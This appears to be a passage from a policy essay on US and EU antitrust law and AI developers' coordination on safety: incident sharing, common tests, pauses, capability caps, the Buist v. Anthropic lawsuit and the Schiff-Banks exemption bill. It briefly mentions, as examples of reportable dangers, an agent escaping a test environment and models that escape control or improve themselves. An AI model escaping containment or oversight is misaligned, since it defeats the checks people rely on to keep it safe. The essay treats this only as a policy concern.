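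The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Hua and Belfield explain in *AI & Antitrust* (2021) that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover and that the rule covers foreign companies that do business in the EU. But Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because less pollution would benefit everyone. Companies could hardly rely on that argument under US law. Hua and Belfield think that AI companies can lawfully cooperate in many ways in Europe, including by exchanging information and setting standards, if they design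 the arrangements carefully.

### Three agreements among AI developers

The legal risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do. If they agree to tell one another about incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, a court would apply the rule of reason. The agreement would probably survive, because it makes every participant's product safer and nobody has promised to sell less. The main risk is that an incident report could also reveal to competitors when a developer plans to release a model or how capable the model is. Developers can reduce that risk by sending reports through a third party that removes commercial details.

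Companies nevertheless hesitate. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. Researchers who want to warn a competitor may first have to wait for their company's lawyers. The article was written by people who helped to develop a bill that would protect such conversations, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. But companies have had similar fears about ordinary cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that companies were afraid to share information about threats, and declared that antitrust law was no obstacle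 to legitimate sharing. Congress still thought it necessary to write an exemption into law the next year.

Suppose the developers adopt a common test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and publish the results. Courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason too. The test would promote competition by helping customers and insurers compare models.

Some companies could write the test to exclude others. In the 1980s, a fire-safety association considered approving plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring. American makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic version, which lost by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A test for AI models would carry less legal risk if outsiders wrote it and small developers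 could take it on the same terms as large ones.

The legal risk rises if the developers also agree on what to do with a model that fails. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that proves dangerous, and others stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court may treat it as a limit on output. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when work must pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market.

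The last agreement caps the growth of capabilities. Suppose the developers promise that no model's score on a common index will rise by more than ten points a year. Such a promise limits what they will develop and sell, so a court might condemn it outright. The companies could reply that judges reserve that treatment for agreements whose effects they know well, and that no court has yet ruled on a pause in AI development. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test, since most of the potential victims are not customers. But if the court then applied the rule of reason, the companies would still have to overcome the engineers' case.

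To hold, a cap needs a clear promise, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating, but Felstead points out that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. Clever drafting cannot solve this problem. Courts also have a good economic reason to be suspicious of these features, because the condition worked out earlier for two companies that keep each other careful, d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), is also a standard condition for a stable price-fixing cartel. Faster detection of cheating makes both kinds of agreement last longer.

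Even modest coordination on timing carries some antitrust risk. A recent executive order asked developers to give the US government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their rivals did too, and according to Just Security, it is doubtful that they could safely agree to this.

### The carmakers' joint delay

American carmakers are the classic example of companies that cooperated on a public danger and apparently made it worse. In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. In what looked like a public-spirited response, the carmakers set up a joint research programme through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls with one another free of charge.

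In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four main carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had used their cooperation since 1953 to hold the technology back. According to the complaint, they had agreed that none would install a new control before the others were ready. They had allegedly delayed one device, which returns crankcase fumes to the engine, by fitting it nationwide to 1963 models when they could have done so a year earlier.

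The best evidence for the charge came from outside the group. In 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which meant it could soon make controls compulsory. The carmakers then said they could have their own ready for the 1966 models.

The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed to end the patent-sharing arrangement and to license their existing patents to anyone without charge. There was no trial, so no court tested the evidence. But the motive is easy to understand. The first carmaker with a working device would have shown regulators that they could require every carmaker to fit one, and the patent agreement would have barred it from charging rivals to use the invention. Sharing safety technology is usually good for the public,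 but in this case it removed the reward for developing the technology first.

In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the scheme.

AI developers could also collude without any secret plot. They might agree that nobody will introduce an expensive safeguard until everyone is ready, and call this a common standard. Such an agreement would end the competition on safety that Amodei calls a race to the top.

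### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies broke section 1 by agreeing to slow the development of competing products. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and say subscriptions will be worth less if the products improve more slowly.

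The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements rather than the leaked emails or confessions that antitrust plaintiffs often depend on. The plaintiffs say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to waive antitrust law for some conversations, which the plaintiffs take as proof that he knew of the legal risk. They take Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as proof of intent. The confirmation came from Lehane, who disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for weeks.

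The plaintiffs want triple damages, a jury trial, and an order to stop the alleged coordination. They do not claim the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety. The companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment the day after the filing, and by early December no formal answer or ruling had appeared in press coverage.

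The alleged agreement is the weakest part of the lawsuit. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often act alike for their own reasons. In September the chief executives praised the idea of pacing, but none of them named a rate, a date or a measure. Companies can also work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would have trouble proving a loss, since Google announced a major improvement in its Gemini models only two months after the September statements.

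Later events may help the plaintiffs more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training and published their loss curves. As far as outsiders know, each company decided to delay on its own, which is lawful. But an agreement to adopt the common limits that Pachocki proposed would be much closer to what the plaintiffs allege than anything the companies said in September.

The lawsuit also discourages companies from making the promises that would do most to slow a race. If Anthropic offered to extend its training delay for each competitor that matched it, a plaintiff's lawyer would call the offer an invitation to restrict output. Developers who want to avoid lawsuits will prefer to act alone or say nothing specific, which gives rivals little assurance.

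### Lawful routes to an agreement

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railways lobbying against truckers, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* say they do not object to joint petitioning. If Congress then ordered developers to stop at a certain level of capability, most of the antitrust problem would disappear because, as Felstead notes, a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone. But the right to petition does not cover a private agreement to slow down while Congress deliberates.

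Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement lawful either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord of September therefore does not protect whatever the signatories agree to at their regular meetings.

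A company that wants reassurance can describe its plan to the Justice Department, which may issue a *business review letter* stating whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, both often take months, and neither prevents private lawsuits or claims under state law. A letter would therefore suit a standing arrangement, such as a shared test, better than an urgent warning. The two agencies could also issue general guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and are considering new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to address AI safety.

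Another route is for an independent standards body to write a common test in open meetings that include customers and small developers. A 2004 law gives such bodies some protection, including a limit on damages if they notify the government, but it does not cover the companies that take part. Those companies can still be held liable if they manipulate the process, as the steel manufacturers did.

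The Defense Production Act comes closest to permitting a supervised cartel. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence requires them. The attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. Participants get a defence against antitrust claims, including private lawsuits, which a review letter does not provide. The government used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. It could in principle cover a pause in AI development, but the president would have to want the agreement, and Trump has dismissed the case for slowing down.

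### Amodei's waiver and the bill in Congress

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two were largely talking about different activities. Altman was right about admitting evaluators, which OpenAI can do on its own, and about exchanging safety methods, which carries little antitrust risk. But Amodei had good reason to be cautious about a joint limit on speed. An agency waiver would not have been enough to protect the companies if they agreed to one, because only Congress can stop subscribers from suing under federal law.

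Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. It would let companies share information about serious dangers, such as models that help make weapons, escape control or dangerously improve themselves. It would also let them agree to delay developing or releasing a model because of such a danger, if they notify the Justice Department first. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill.

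An antitrust exemption has since become politically harder to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

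Most of the antitrust experts who replied to a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow AI for safety, but they welcomed guidance from the agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not otherwise keep it safe. At least one would accept an exemption, fearing that without clear rules companies would gradually weaken the norms of competition.

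The panel disagreed about whether existing law leaves enough room for companies to cooperate on safety. Some members thought the rule of reason could already accommodate genuine safety work. One objected that officials would then have to weigh safety against lost competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and which antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do. The objection is persuasive for a cap on capabilities but much less so for sharing incident reports, which reduces competition very little. Guidance would therefore settle the easier cases, but a binding agreement to slow down would still need the Defense Production Act or a new law.

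### The charge of a cartel

Opponents of the companies' plans can object without assuming bad faith. Suppose that three developers each earn 10 units a year from their current models and spend 8 on building the next ones. None would spend less alone, because its customers would move to a competitor's better model. If all three agree to halve this spending, each keeps its customers and its profit rises from 2 to 6. The developers could sincerely believe that slowing down is safer, but they would gain the extra profit even if they spent none of it on safety. Customers would pay the same for models that improve more slowly. In Gan's model of three laboratories, described earlier, the common rule that sharply lowers the risk of catastrophe also maximises the laboratories' joint profit.

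A slowdown can also protect the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would make its competitors adopt testing and auditing practices that it already has, and he expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the companies' sincerity because they ask for regulation and for permission to agree on limits at the same time.

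Embedded evaluators might not prevent abuse. Karpf points out that supervisors inside banks are required by the government and backed by the threat of heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside, he expects them to apply for the engineers' jobs, and if the industry's funders pay them more, they will depend on those funders. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

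David Sacks makes the case from the opposite political direction. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how he accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks considers AI "too powerful to centralize" and says that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open models. He thinks a licensing agency would leave models in long queues while China's developers carried on.

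### The reply

Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August. He said that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Existing law partly supports this claim, since California's SB 53 exempts start-ups from most of its requirements. The waiting period he has since proposed would also exempt start-ups.

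Exempting small companies does not fully answer the charge. A speed limit on the leaders lets a follower catch up, but once it reaches the frontier it must obey the same limit, so it can draw level with Anthropic and then find it much harder to overtake. Followers get a chance to catch up and the leader gets some protection against being overtaken, so either side could describe the rule as favouring the other.

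Kahn argues that regulation and competition can coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Large chains probably find compliance easier, but the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is evidence against the claim that any regulation leads to monopoly. It is less useful for judging whether a particular AI rule is fair, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model and the restaurants did not jointly write the hygiene code.

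Ferguson's suspicion is understandable, but a company can consistently ask for a law eventually and for permission to coordinate until there is one. The danger is that the temporary permission becomes a substitute for the law. Karpf's objection to evaluators is stronger, at least while they depend on Anthropic's consent. METR did publish an awkward finding about Anthropic in November, which counts against the idea that evaluators are merely decorative, but one finding in the first months is little evidence of how they will behave after several years. Amodei's later proposal to make evaluators compulsory meets the demand for legal force but doesn't settle who pays them.

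Karpf and Sacks agree that Anthropic should not shape the rules, but Karpf wants stronger public enforcement, while Sacks opposes a new agency. The risk of capture is thus a reason to keep companies from controlling the rules, but it does not by itself show how strict the rules should be.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

The Schiff-Banks bill contains several useful tests. A company that claims the exemption has to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose played no more than an "insubstantial" part. It must also have internal controls that limit the use of shared information for other purposes. The attorney general can ask a court to stop even an honest agreement if it is likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a reckless developer take the lead.

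The bill also has gaps. Companies have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but they do not have to wait for approval. An earlier House version would also have required them to notify the FTC, according to the House Rules Committee (2026). The public would not see the notices. That may be necessary when a notice describes how to misuse a model, but the bill would also hide the existence and length of the delay. Customers would not know that a company had agreed with a rival to delay a product they were waiting for.

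A better design would tie each delay to a specific danger and end it on a fixed date unless an independent body found that the danger remained. The carmakers' alleged agreement had no such condition, and only outside suppliers revealed how long the delay needed to be. Companies should also have to show what they do with the money they save. If they spend 4 units less on building the next model and 4 more on safety research, they make no profit from the delay, but if safety spending stays the same, they look much more like a cartel.

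An agreement should set a minimum level of safety and never a maximum, so that any company can introduce a better safeguard before its rivals. Companies should not use it to discuss prices, customers or salaries, since developers that compete fiercely for researchers would all save money by agreeing not to compete. New companies should be able to join on the same terms and should not face costly duties until their models become dangerous. Evaluators' pay should come from a source the companies do not control, such as a compulsory levy that a public body distributes. Evaluators should also have to wait before working for a developer they have assessed.

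Pachocki's proposal meets some of these conditions, since outsiders could examine whether developers had reached the safety milestone attached to each limit. But if the companies judged that themselves, they could prolong a profitable delay or end an expensive one, and the public would have no good way to tell.
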